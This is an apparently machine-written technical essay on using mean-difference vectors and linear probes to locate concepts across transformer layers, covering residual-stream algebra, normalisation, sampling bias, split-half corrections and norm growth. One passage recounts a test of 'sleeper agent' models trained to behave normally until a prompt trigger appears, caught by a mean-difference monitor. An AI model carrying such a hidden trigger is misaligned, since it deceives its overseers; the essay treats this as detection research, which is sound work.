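# Locating Concepts in Transformer Layers with Mean-Difference Vectors: Artifacts and Controls

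## What a peak across layers is taken to show

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long vector of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 96 in GPT-3, and their values at each layer are called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, often ask where in the stack a model deals with some concept, such as whether a film review is favourable or a statement is true. They commonly run the model on texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, measure how far apart the two sets of activations are at each layer, and look for the layer where the gap is widest.

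Researchers often treat the peak layer as the best place to detect the concept, the best place to alter it, or the place where the model computes it. These are different conclusions, and whether a peak supports any of them depends partly on how a transformer carries information from one layer to the next.

### The residual stream

Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Both blocks add their output to the vector they receive and leave the old contents in the sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of transformers around this running total, the residual stream. If $h_0$ is the vector for the token as it enters the model, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer $k$ add,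 then the stream after layer $l$ is

$$h_l = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{l} (a_k + m_k).$$

By default, therefore, whatever layer 5 adds is still in the sum at layer 20, unless a layer in between cancels it by writing the opposite vector. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

The blocks do not read the stream as it stands. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note that modern models consistently normalise before each block. This is pre-normalisation: the block $f$ receives a rescaled copy of the stream, and its output goes back into the unscaled original,

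$$x \leftarrow x + f(\mathrm{Norm}(x)).$$

The rescaling brings every vector to the same length, up to some learned adjustments. If the stream at some layer doubled in length without changing direction, the next block would produce the same output, but the values a researcher recorded from the stream would be twice as large. Some newer models also normalise the output of each block; *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. This makes the additions to the stream more regular in size but does not rescale the stream, which is their sum.

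Interpretability papers often omit normalisation from their equations. Two large surveys, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), both do this. The omission does little harm when splitting one model run into the contributions of its parts, but it is riskier when comparing the lengths of vectors at different depths, as many layer-by-layer plots do.

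After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. Those scores become the probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer to see which tokens already score highest there. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B, and the token C might enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 but reach first place only at the last layer. The method assumes that middle layers store information in the format the unembedding needs, which may not be true.

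### From two sets of texts to one vector

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) uses film reviews generated from a template. A positive one reads "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", and a negative one has "horrible" and "hated" in place of "incredible" and "enjoyed". To get a mean-difference vector from such texts, one runs the model on all of them and records the residual stream at one layer and one token position (here the last token, "is"). The vector is the average over the positive reviews minus the average over the negative ones.

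Suppose activations had two coordinates instead of thousands, and two positive reviews gave (3, 1) and (5, 1) while their negative counterparts gave (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), so the mean-difference vector is (3, −1). Its length, about 3.2, is the raw difference norm. Subtracting within each pair first gives (2, 0) and (4, −2), which also average to (3, −1). *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) points out that the two calculations give exactly the same vector for matched pairs. Pairing therefore helps only through the choice of texts, because the two texts in each pair can share everything except the sentiment words.

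The token position matters as much as the layer. At the final "is", the model is about to write "great" or "terrible", so the activations there partly reflect its prediction of that word. Tigges and colleagues instead computed their vectors at the adjective, before the end of the review. Any mean difference is also a single direction, which may leave out too much. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for sentiment structure that depends on how a text uses the sentiment, which one shared direction would miss.

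A linear probe also yields a direction, but it has to be trained. The researcher fits a weight for each coordinate, usually by logistic regression, so that the weighted sum of the activations predicts the label. A mean-difference vector can predict the label without training if the researcher projects each text's activations onto it and puts the boundary halfway between the two classes' average projections. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) runs this mean-difference classifier alongside a logistic probe because the classifier has no learned weights or regularisation penalty that could help or hurt its performance.

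The mean-difference and logistic regression directions can differ even on clean data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case in which the direction for truth is not orthogonal to the direction for an unrelated feature. If the unrelated feature varies equally among true and false statements, it averages out, and the mean difference points along the truth direction. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from truth, which reduces interference from the unrelated feature. That direction may separate the training data better but reflect less accurately how the model stores the concept.

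Two directions that look interchangeable on the texts used to compute them can still perform differently on other text. For sentiment, Tigges and colleagues found that the mean-difference and logistic-regression directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small had a cosine similarity of 0.991, an angle of less than eight degrees. They then took the most extreme tokens along each direction in ordinary web text and used GPT-4 to judge the tokens' sentiment. The logistic-regression direction agreed with GPT-4 89% of the time, and the mean-difference direction 80%.

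### Layer profiles and the "best layer"

A layer profile plots the same measurement at every layer. The measurement may be the raw difference norm, the accuracy of a probe on held-out texts, or the separation S(l), which divides the difference norm by the spread within each class. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, describes choosing the layer where the profile peaks as the dominant way of extracting a concept. Henry objects that the peak shows where a concept is most legible but not how it got there.

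People choose a best layer for different purposes, one of which is monitoring. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 test by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector was a mean-difference vector built from prompts in which the assistant answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. It distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99% (the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one). A monitor needs a layer that works, and often many layers do. *Geometric Evolution Maps*, a companion to Henry's paper, tested 102 combinations of concept and model, comparing mean-difference detectors at the separation peak with detectors at a later layer where the direction had settled. The average gap was 0.0055 AUROC, and its confidence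 interval included zero.

Steering, which adds a multiple of the vector to the activations during a run to change the output, is more sensitive to the choice of layer, and many researchers choose the layer by trying them all. *Where to Steer* (2026) does this for its fixed-layer baseline, taking the layer with the highest average steerability. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) chooses the layer the same way for 14 models that it steers towards using analogies. It also reports that the best layers fall near the depth at which the analogy vector stops changing much from layer to layer, which would be a shortcut for finding them, but its figures support this only loosely. The selected layer comes before that depth in every model, and by ten or more layers in six of the 14. Three of those six are Gemma base models on which steering scored poorly at every layer, so their "best" layers may mean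 little.

Other methods choose which layers to steer by testing how well a concept can be read there. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) intervenes only at layers where the steering vector, used as a classifier on the data it came from, reaches an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) above 0.7. This filter is sensible under the assumption that the layers where a concept is easy to read are also the layers where changing it has an effect.

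Some papers treat a peak as evidence about the model itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes on the last token, found that accuracy peaked by layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B and around the middle of other models, and placed emotion processing there. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) says a mid-depth peak in truth probes is consistent with richer semantic information in intermediate layers. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) also places positive and negative sentiment in the middle layers of Llama models, but it finds emotion most readable in the initial layers, which conflicts with the result for Llama 3.2 1B. The difference may come from the data or from the readout, since this last paper got better results by pooling over the whole text than by using the last token. Either way, the peak's location seems to depend on conditions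 that a claim like "the model processes emotion at layer 10" leaves out.

### Readable, computed, used

A peak in a layer profile serves as evidence for three claims, which are worth stating separately.

- *Readable here*: of all the layers, this is the one where a simple linear function of the activations best tells the two sets of texts apart.
- *Computed here*: the blocks at or just below this layer produce the distinction, which the stream did not hold in that form before.
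- *Used from here*: later blocks take the distinction from the stream at this layer, so that changing it there changes the output.

Probe accuracy on held-out texts is direct evidence about the first claim, but it does not settle the second, because each layer adds to the residual stream and earlier information can remain there. A distinction that layer 5 writes may become easiest to read at layer 15, after other layers have strengthened it or removed competing information, and then stay readable through the last layer. The emotion paper infers from its profile that layers past the middle add little further processing. However, the curve would also be flat if those layers used the emotion to produce an answer and left the original signal in place.

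A sharp rise is better evidence of computation than a peak is. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept's "belief point" as the layer where the average probe score increases most over the previous layer. For truthfulness, this was layer 14 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 1 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B, a wide gap if the belief point marks a stage that models share. The score is also the dot product of the probe direction and the unnormalised residual stream, so it can rise because the stream's norm grows. A peak is also hard to read as the point where a concept is complete, because according to *Geometric Evolution Maps*, the concept's direction is typically still rotating at the layer where separation peaks.

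Testing the third claim requires an intervention. In activation patching, the experimenter replaces an activation with the one from another input and measures the change in output. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and a request to label it true or false. They then swapped in activations from a run with Toronto in place of Chicago. Three groups of activations shifted the answer. The first, over the city name, probably encoded the city. The second was over the end of the statement and its full stop, and Marks and Tegmark took it to hold the statement's truth. The third yielded words like "true" when passed through the unembedding. They drew their truth vectors from the second group, at layer 15, so they chose the layer by its effect on the output rather than by the height of a curve.

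How well a probe can read a concept at a layer may differ slightly or greatly from how much the model uses it there. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. In one of them, MDLM, probe accuracy peaked at layer 8, while steering worked best slightly earlier, at layers 5 to 7. SEDD, which has the same architecture but a different training loss, responded far more strongly to steering at layers 8 to 10 than at 5 to 7. Palit and colleagues report a clearer separation in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the features that contributed only to their toxicity probe cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the model's top choice for the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed that choice every time and left the score at 101.8. The toxicity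 signal was readable at that layer without driving the next token, though it could still affect later ones.

Barez and colleagues similarly accept probing as evidence that information is present, but not that the model relies on it. They also consider it appropriate to use probing to compare how strongly information is encoded across layers. This is more permissive than it looks, because the comparison is fair only if the measure means the same thing at layer 5 as at layer 25.

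### Other ways to get a peak

Several things besides the model's handling of a concept can put a peak in a layer profile.

- Norm growth: the stream in pre-normalised models tends to lengthen with depth, exponentially in some cases according to *Peri-LN* (2025), and a longer stream can stretch every difference within it.
- Anisotropy: activations spread very unevenly over directions, so a gap that happens to fall along one of the few dominant directions can look large and mean little.
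- Sampling noise: two averages over a small number of texts differ by chance even when the model treats both sets alike, and they differ more at layers where activations vary more.
- Confounded examples: the two sets of texts may differ in length, vocabulary or plausibility as well as in the concept, and the peak may belong to one of those.
- Output proximity: late activations reflect the token the model is about to produce, so a contrast between reviews that call for "great" and reviews that call for "terrible" can peak near the top because the next words differ.

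## What the algebra and statistics of a mean difference allow

Much of a mean-difference vector's behavior across layers can be predicted from the transformer's design and elementary statistics. Differences accumulate from layer to layer, their size has no fixed unit, and estimating them from a finite number of texts makes them look larger than they are.

### A running total of differences

Write $\Delta_l$ for the mean-difference vector after layer $l$. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the formula for the residual stream carries over directly:

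$$\Delta_l = \Delta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{l} (\Delta a_k + \Delta m_k).$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is the mean difference in embeddings between the two text sets, and $\Delta a_k$ and $\Delta m_k$ are the mean differences in the outputs of layer $k$'s attention and feed-forward blocks. The equation is exact for any pair of text sets. A large difference at layer 20 may therefore come mostly from layer 5's output, or from the difference between the words themselves.

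The film-review template of Tigges and colleagues shows that this depends on position. At the adjective, "incredible" and "horrible" have different embeddings, so $\Delta_0$ is above zero. At the final "is", both classes have the same token, so $\Delta_0$ is zero. In models that add a position vector, this also requires the reviews to have the same number of tokens. Any difference at "is" in later layers must then come from attention to earlier words.

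To separate what a layer adds from what it inherits, one can take the per-layer increment

$$u_l = \Delta_l - \Delta_{l-1} = \Delta a_l + \Delta m_l .$$

The raw difference norm depends on the increment through

$$\lVert\Delta_l\rVert^2 = \lVert\Delta_{l-1}\rVert^2 + 2\,\Delta_{l-1}\!\cdot u_l + \lVert u_l\rVert^2 .$$

Adding an increment of length 4 to a difference of length 3 gives a difference of length 7 if the two point the same way, 5 if they are at right angles, and 1 if they are opposed. A layer can also change the difference a great deal while the profile stays flat. If the incoming difference is (3, 0) and the layer adds (−3, 3), the outgoing difference is (0, 3). Its length is still 3, although the increment has length 4.2 and the direction has turned by 90 degrees. Henry defines a "velocity" as the change in a smoothed S(l) from one layer to the next, which would not detect such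 a turn if the spread stayed the same. The cosine between the directions at consecutive layers, which the same paper also measures, would detect it.

The increment rules out inheritance, but it does not show that a layer computed the distinction. Layer 12 may write a large difference only because it amplifies one that layer 3 wrote. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that the sum describes a run that has already happened. Adding a vector to the stream at one layer changes the later terms too, because each block responds non-linearly to what it reads. The essay also notes that a network without skip connections fits the same formula, with a weight of one on the latest layer and zero on the others. The additive form therefore guarantees nothing about how a difference at one layer affects the next.

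### Moving the peak without changing the output

A thought experiment shows a further problem with the raw norm. In a pre-normalised transformer, we multiply the stream by a positive constant $c$ after some layer $m$, and also multiply everything that later blocks write by $c$.

The first block after layer $m$ now receives $\mathrm{Norm}(c\,h_m)$, which equals $\mathrm{Norm}(h_m)$ apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations include to avoid division by zero. The block's output is $c$ times what it was before, and so is the stream it is added to. The same holds for every later block. The final normalisation removes $c$ before the unembedding, so the model gives the same probabilities for every token, even though every difference norm after layer $m$ is $c$ times larger.

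Suppose the raw norm peaks at 10 at layer 12, falls to 6 by layer 20 and keeps falling. Doubling the stream from layer 20 onwards raises the norm at layer 20 to 12 and makes that layer the peak. Scaling each layer by its own constant could give the raw profile any shape, as long as no value in it was zero. A researcher who took the peak as the place where the model handles the concept would reach different conclusions about two models with identical outputs.

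The argument is limited because an ordinary transformer's skip connections carry the stream forward unchanged, leaving nowhere to apply the extra multiplication. Adjusting the weights alone can multiply the embeddings and all the writes by the same constant, but this scales the whole profile and leaves the peak at the same layer. The relative lengths at layers 5 and 25 are therefore not arbitrary in a trained model. They affect how much a new write can turn the stream, since a write of length 3 has more effect on a stream of length 30 than on a stream of length 300.

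Normalisation is a reason not to compare raw norms across layers. After normalisation, a difference of length 3 in a stream of length 300 reaches the next block at a tenth of the size it would have in a stream of length 30. Measurements in many models show that streams lengthen with depth, and where they do, the raw norm exaggerates late differences relative to what the blocks receive.

Some linear probes also have this problem. Logistic regression usually penalizes large weights. When activations are ten times larger, weights a tenth as large give the same scores, and the squared penalty on them is a hundredth as large. The same penalty setting therefore constrains the probe less at layers with longer vectors, unless the researcher first rescales the activations to a common scale.

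### How much freedom the coordinates have

Rescaling is a special case of a change of coordinates. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, considers a hidden vector $h$ that goes straight into a linear map $W$. For any invertible matrix $D$, replacing $h$ by $Dh$ and $W$ by $WD^{-1}$ leaves the output the same, since $WD^{-1}Dh = Wh$, but it can change the lengths of the hidden vectors and the angles between them.

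Cain inserted such transformations into trained networks. In a two-layer network for recognising handwritten digits, the output scores moved by at most about 0.000015 and every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of hidden vectors changed by 0.1328 on average. Cain also compared each vector's ten nearest neighbours before and after. The mean Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.7209. Two lists of ten with that overlap share roughly eight neighbours, so about 16% were replaced, not the 28% or so that Cain reports. In a small convolutional network for the CIFAR-10 image set, the average change in cosine was 0.0501 and the overlap was 0.7228. Stronger distortions had larger effects. When $D$ stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, the cosines in the convolutional network moved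 by about 0.08 and 37% of vectors got a new nearest neighbour.

Both networks were small, and neither was a transformer. Cain changed a single hidden layer and left residual pathways and normalisation for later work. Residual pathways and normalisation considerably reduce the freedom. Root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm), the version in many current models, divides a vector by its typical coordinate size, which commutes with rotations but not with stretches. Because every block reads from and writes to the same residual stream, any rotation has to be the same everywhere. *ARO* (2026) describes this as a coupled rotation of all the matrices that touch the residual stream.

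RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which would break the rotational symmetry, but *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that the gains can be folded into the next linear layer. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) credits the symmetry to Ashkboos and colleagues, and shows that the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, reduces to the RMSNorm case. If the gains are not folded in, fewer changes of coordinates leave the model's output exactly the same. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) uses reorderings of the coordinates, since the gains can be reordered with them.

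A rotation preserves every length and angle, so it does not change the difference norm or the cosine between two concept directions. Cain's figures therefore do not show that cosines in a transformer's residual stream are arbitrary in the same way. As in Cain's case, though, a transformer's predictions alone do not determine the distances between its activations, so a claim based on distance needs a reason for its choice of units.

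### The sampling floor

Even with the right units, an estimated difference is too long on average. The researcher has $n_A$ texts with the concept and $n_B$ without it, and computes $\hat\Delta = \Delta + \varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference and $\varepsilon$ is the error from having only those texts. The error averages to zero over repeated samples, but its squared length does not. If the texts are independent draws, then

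$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\Delta\rVert^2 = \lVert\Delta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_A)}{n_A} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)}{n_B}.$$

$\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ are the covariance matrices within each class, and the trace, tr, sums the variances of all the coordinates. The review *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives a correction from Bai and Saranadasa (1996) that estimates the two extra terms and subtracts them.

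The formula implies a floor for S(l). With $n$ texts in each class and no true difference, the expected squared norm is $(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B)/n$. S(l) squared divides this by half the sum of the traces, which leaves $2/n$, so the floor for S(l) is about $\sqrt{2/n}$. This is about 0.09 for 250 texts per class and 0.32 for 20. The floor does not depend on the layer or the number of coordinates.

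The floor of the raw norm does depend on the layer. It equals S(l)'s floor times the total spread, so if that spread is 50 at layer 5 and 500 at layer 25, chance alone gives raw norms of about 4.5 and 45. Comparing two random halves of a single set of texts would therefore appear to show a concept that strengthens with depth.

The bias matters most for weak concepts and small samples. With 250 texts per class, a true separation of 0.5 is measured as about 0.51, which is harmless, but a true separation of 0.05 is measured as about 0.10. Matched pairs lower the floor when the two texts in each pair vary together, because their shared variation cancels. The added term is then the variance of the within-pair differences divided by the number of pairs. The floor of 0.09 is therefore probably too high for carefully matched pairs, such as the 250 per concept in Henry's examples.

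Chance values also scatter around the floor, and the amount of scatter depends on how evenly variance is spread over directions. If about 1,000 directions have similar shares of the total variance, the squared norm of a chance difference typically varies by only 4 or 5% between samples of texts. If one direction holds nearly all the variance, S(l) depends almost entirely on the chance difference along that direction, and with 250 texts per class it exceeds 0.17 about one time in twenty. Chance differences also carry over from one layer to the next, so sampling error tends to produce smooth bumps, and a curve's smoothness is poor evidence that its peak is real.

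### Multiplying two halves

Splitting the texts removes the bias without any estimate of the variances. The researcher computes one mean-difference vector from each half and takes the dot product of the two, in place of one vector's product with itself:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\hat\Delta_1 \cdot \hat\Delta_2] = \lVert\Delta\rVert^2 .$$

The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average. If the model treats the two classes alike, the product is slightly negative as often as it is slightly positive, and it averages zero. Dividing the product by half the sum of the traces gives a corrected version of S(l) squared.

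Neuroimaging researchers arrived at this method when comparing patterns of brain activity. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, explain that an ordinary squared distance also squares the noise, so the estimate grows with the noise level and comparisons between brain regions with different amounts of noise are misleading. The same problem arises when comparing layers with different spreads. To solve it, Diedrichsen and colleagues first rescale the data by the noise covariance, which turns the ordinary distance into the Mahalanobis distance. They then divide the scanning runs into partitions, multiply the pattern difference from one partition by the difference from the rest, and average over partitions.

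*Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) compared several kinds of measure on simulations and four brain-imaging datasets. It favored the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance over classifier accuracy, partly because the distance has a meaningful zero and accuracy reduces a graded quantity to right or wrong answers. Guggenmos and colleagues (2018) recommended the cross-validated Euclidean distance as a default for magnetoencephalography, which records magnetic fields from the brain. This distance omits the covariance rescaling, so it equals the split-half product above.

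A single split into halves uses the data inefficiently. The variance formula of Diedrichsen and colleagues implies that, when there is no true difference, using two partitions doubles the variance compared with using very many, while using ten raises it by only about 11%. Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, use every product of two different examples and leave out only the product of each example with itself. These self-products cause the bias and, as Chen and Qin point out, contribute nothing useful to the test.

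The method also applies to language models, but the noise has a different source. A brain responds slightly differently each time it sees the same picture, whereas a model normally produces the same activations for the same text. All the noise in a mean-difference vector therefore comes from the choice of texts, so the texts in different halves must be independent of each other, and both members of a matched pair belong in the same half. If all the texts come from one template, an accident of its wording appears in both halves, and the multiplication does not remove it. The same is true of any systematic difference between the classes, such as one set of texts being longer.

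### Three ways to divide by the spread

Correcting the numerator leaves the question of what to divide it by. Let $\Sigma_W = \tfrac12(\Sigma_A + \Sigma_B)$ be the average within-class covariance, dropping the layer from the notation. The separation is

$$S = \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)}} .$$

The denominator counts variation in every direction, including those in which the classes do not differ. An alternative is to project each text's activation onto one direction $w$ and use only the spread of the projections:

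$$d'(w) = \frac{|w\cdot\Delta|}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_W\, w}} .$$

This is the standardised difference, or d-prime. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) computes it along the mean-difference vector. Fisher's criterion is the square of this ratio, with $w$ free to vary. The direction $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta$ maximises the criterion, where it equals $\Delta^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta$, the squared Mahalanobis distance between the classes.

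A two-coordinate example shows how much S and d′ can differ. Let the within-class standard deviation be 1 on the first coordinate and 10 on the second, with no correlation. A mean difference of (2, 0) gives S = 0.20 and d′ = 2, while a difference of (0, 2) gives the same S but d′ = 0.20, so only the first pair of classes is easy to tell apart. If the difference is (2, 2), d′ is 0.40 along the mean-difference vector, because the projection includes the noisy coordinate, and 2.0 along Fisher's direction, which gives that coordinate very little weight. Henry acknowledges that S(l) is not Fisher's criterion and that two layers with equal S(l) can differ in how separable the classes are. The variance of real activations is uneven enough across directions for this to matter.

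None of the measures changes when the same vector is added to every activation. They differ in what else they ignore.

| Measure | Formula | Unchanged by |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference norm | $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ | Rotation |
| Separation S | $\lVert\Delta\rVert / \sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)}$ | Rotation; multiplying all activations by a constant |
| d′ along the mean difference | $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 / \sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma_W\Delta}$ | The same two, and changes in spread at right angles to the mean difference |
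| Fisher's criterion at its maximum | $\Delta^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta$ | Any invertible linear map |

Every measure below the raw norm is unchanged by rescaling, but only Fisher's criterion is also unchanged by the arbitrary stretches that Cain applied. Whitening by the within-class covariance makes S unchanged by them too, since S then equals the square root of Fisher's criterion divided by the number of coordinates.

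The most robust measure is the hardest to estimate because it requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, and with 4,096 coordinates and 500 texts, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse. Chen and Qin report that Hotelling's test, the classical test that uses this inverse, loses power as the number of dimensions approaches the number of examples and is undefined beyond it. Diedrichsen and colleagues shrink the covariance matrix towards its diagonal to make it invertible. The resulting measure is no longer exactly invariant, because the diagonal depends on the choice of coordinates. Henry uses the weaker measure, which does not need the inverse.

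The main danger with d′ is measuring it on the same texts used to compute the direction. Suppose a model's activations have the same distribution for two sets of 250 texts and vary equally in 4,096 directions. Projected onto the mean-difference vector from those same texts, the two sets have a d′ of about $\sqrt{2 \times 4096/250} \approx 5.7$, which looks like almost perfect separation. On new texts, the signed difference between the sets averages zero. Real activations vary mainly in far fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller, but the direction and d′ should still be computed on separate sets of texts.

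*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that d′ correlated with how well steering worked across 36 datasets of contrasting behaviours. This comparison is between datasets rather than layers, so it does not show that the layer with the highest d′ is the best one to steer.

### Processing does not create information

A rising probe curve invites the reading that the model knows more about the concept at later layers. Information theory rules this out in one sense. The data-processing inequality holds that if $Z$ is computed from $Y$, then $Z$ cannot contain more information about a label $T$ than $Y$ does:

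$$I(T;Z) \le I(T;Y).$$

The activations at all positions of layer 20 are a function of those at layer 19, and ultimately of the text. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to BERT, an earlier transformer that reads whole sentences. They assumed that no two sentences give exactly the same vectors, a mild assumption if one ignores rounding. One could then in principle recover a sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly the same information as the sentence, about grammar or anything else.

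An ideal probe with access to every position would therefore produce a flat layer profile. Real probes are limited, so their scores vary across layers, and a rise means that the information has become easier for that kind of probe to extract. For example, Pimentel and colleagues trained neural-network probes to name each word's part of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's vectors or fastText vectors, which ignore context. In theory BERT's vectors can never do worse, since they determine the word. Yet the estimated information about part of speech was higher for BERT in only five languages, and in Turkish it was lower by 4.2% of the total uncertainty about the label. BERT's vectors had to contain the information, but the probes could not learn to extract all of it from the available training data.

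Easier extraction can still result from real computation. Take "good" and "not bad" as positive phrases and "bad" and "not good" as negative ones. Each of the three words occurs once in each class, so if we add up the word embeddings in each phrase, the mean difference between the classes is exactly zero, and no linear probe on those sums can separate them. Yet the words in each phrase determine its sentiment. A model that combines "not" with the adjective and writes the result to the stream does useful work by creating a mean difference, even though it adds no information.

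Pimentel and colleagues advise using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the information present. This advice defeats the purpose of a layer profile, since a better probe brings the curve closer to flat. They do note the argument that simple probes may reveal whether information is in a form that later parts of a network can easily use. A linear probe is a plausible but imperfect stand-in for the next block, which begins by normalising the stream and applying a linear map but then processes the result non-linearly.

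The inequality applies to all positions together. At a single position, information can increase because attention brings it in from elsewhere. The vector for the final "is" in the review template starts out identical for positive and negative reviews, so it holds no information about sentiment. A probe there can improve at a later layer because attention has brought that information in, while the same probe on the adjective might show no change at that layer. However, Pimentel and colleagues' uniqueness assumption implies that even a single contextual vector identifies its sentence. The information may therefore arrive at the first layer that attends to the adjective, as a signal too faint for a practical probe to detect, which later layers make larger or cleaner.

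### Why training accuracy shows nothing

How easily a linear probe extracts a concept has to be measured on new texts, because the probe can fit its training texts whatever their labels. It fits them if its weights $w$ make $w \cdot x_i$ equal +1 for each text in one class and −1 for each text in the other, where $x_i$ is the activation vector of text $i$. With 500 texts and 4,096 coordinates, this gives 500 equations in 4,096 unknowns, which have a solution for any labels whenever the 500 activation vectors are linearly independent.

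Thomas Cover's counting theorem, published in 1965, covers larger samples too. For $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, no $d$ of which are linearly dependent, the number of labellings that a plane through the origin can separate is

$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) proves this by adding one point at a time. When $N$ is no greater than $d$, the sum equals $2^N$, which is every possible labelling. When $N = 2d$, the sum is half of the possible labellings. An earlier report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), took $2d$ as the natural capacity of such a classifier, or two random examples per weight. For 4,096 coordinates, that is 8,192 texts, more than many contrast sets contain.

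Cover also asked when the training examples determine the label of a new one. A new point is ambiguous if two planes fit the training data but disagree about it. For random labels, the counting formula implies that in high dimensions nearly every new point is ambiguous until the training set exceeds about $2d$ examples, and that a third are still ambiguous at $4d$ examples. Cover's analysis leaves out the clustering of real categories, which lets a probe succeed on far fewer texts. Held-out accuracy measures whether the activations at a layer cluster by concept.

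The theorem's condition, that the vectors are independent, can also fail in practice. At the final "is", before any attention, every review has the same vector, so no probe can separate even the training set. After one layer, the vectors may differ just enough to be independent, and training accuracy can then jump to 100% for both true and random labels.

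## Measurements of activation size across layers

The raw difference norm exaggerates late layers more when the norm of the residual stream grows faster across layers. The residual stream's norm grows in most pre-normalised models, but the rates vary widely.

### How fast the stream grows

By 2023, interpretability researchers had noticed the growth in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. From layer 5 to layer 41, the average length of its residual-stream vectors grows exponentially, by about 4.5% per layer. This average excludes the first token of each text, whose very large activations follow a different curve. Even within this family of architectures, some models from the research group EleutherAI have residual-stream vectors that shrink over part of the model's depth.

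Activations also grow across layers in newer models. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems and found that the norm of the residual stream grew rapidly. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, measured activation size in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B at the equals sign that ends an arithmetic prompt. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, report activation sizes for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B.

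| Model | Total growth | Growth per layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 3.1 (layers 4 to 24) | 1.058 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3.7 (layers 4 to 28) | 1.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 (layers 4 to 28) | 1.095 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.3 (analysed range) | 1.111 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5 (analysed range) | 1.077 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 (analysed range) | 1.326 |

For GPT-J, Pythia and Llama, the last column gives the total growth spread evenly over the layers. For the other three models, it gives the rates that Dhor and Chen report, which cannot be averages over the whole depth. At 1.111 per layer, activations in GPT-2 small would take about 14 layers to grow 4.3 times, but the model has only 12. At 1.326 per layer, activations in Qwen3-8B would grow more than 20,000 times over its 36 layers. The reported rates probably describe particular ranges of layers, so growth in these models is less even than a single rate suggests.

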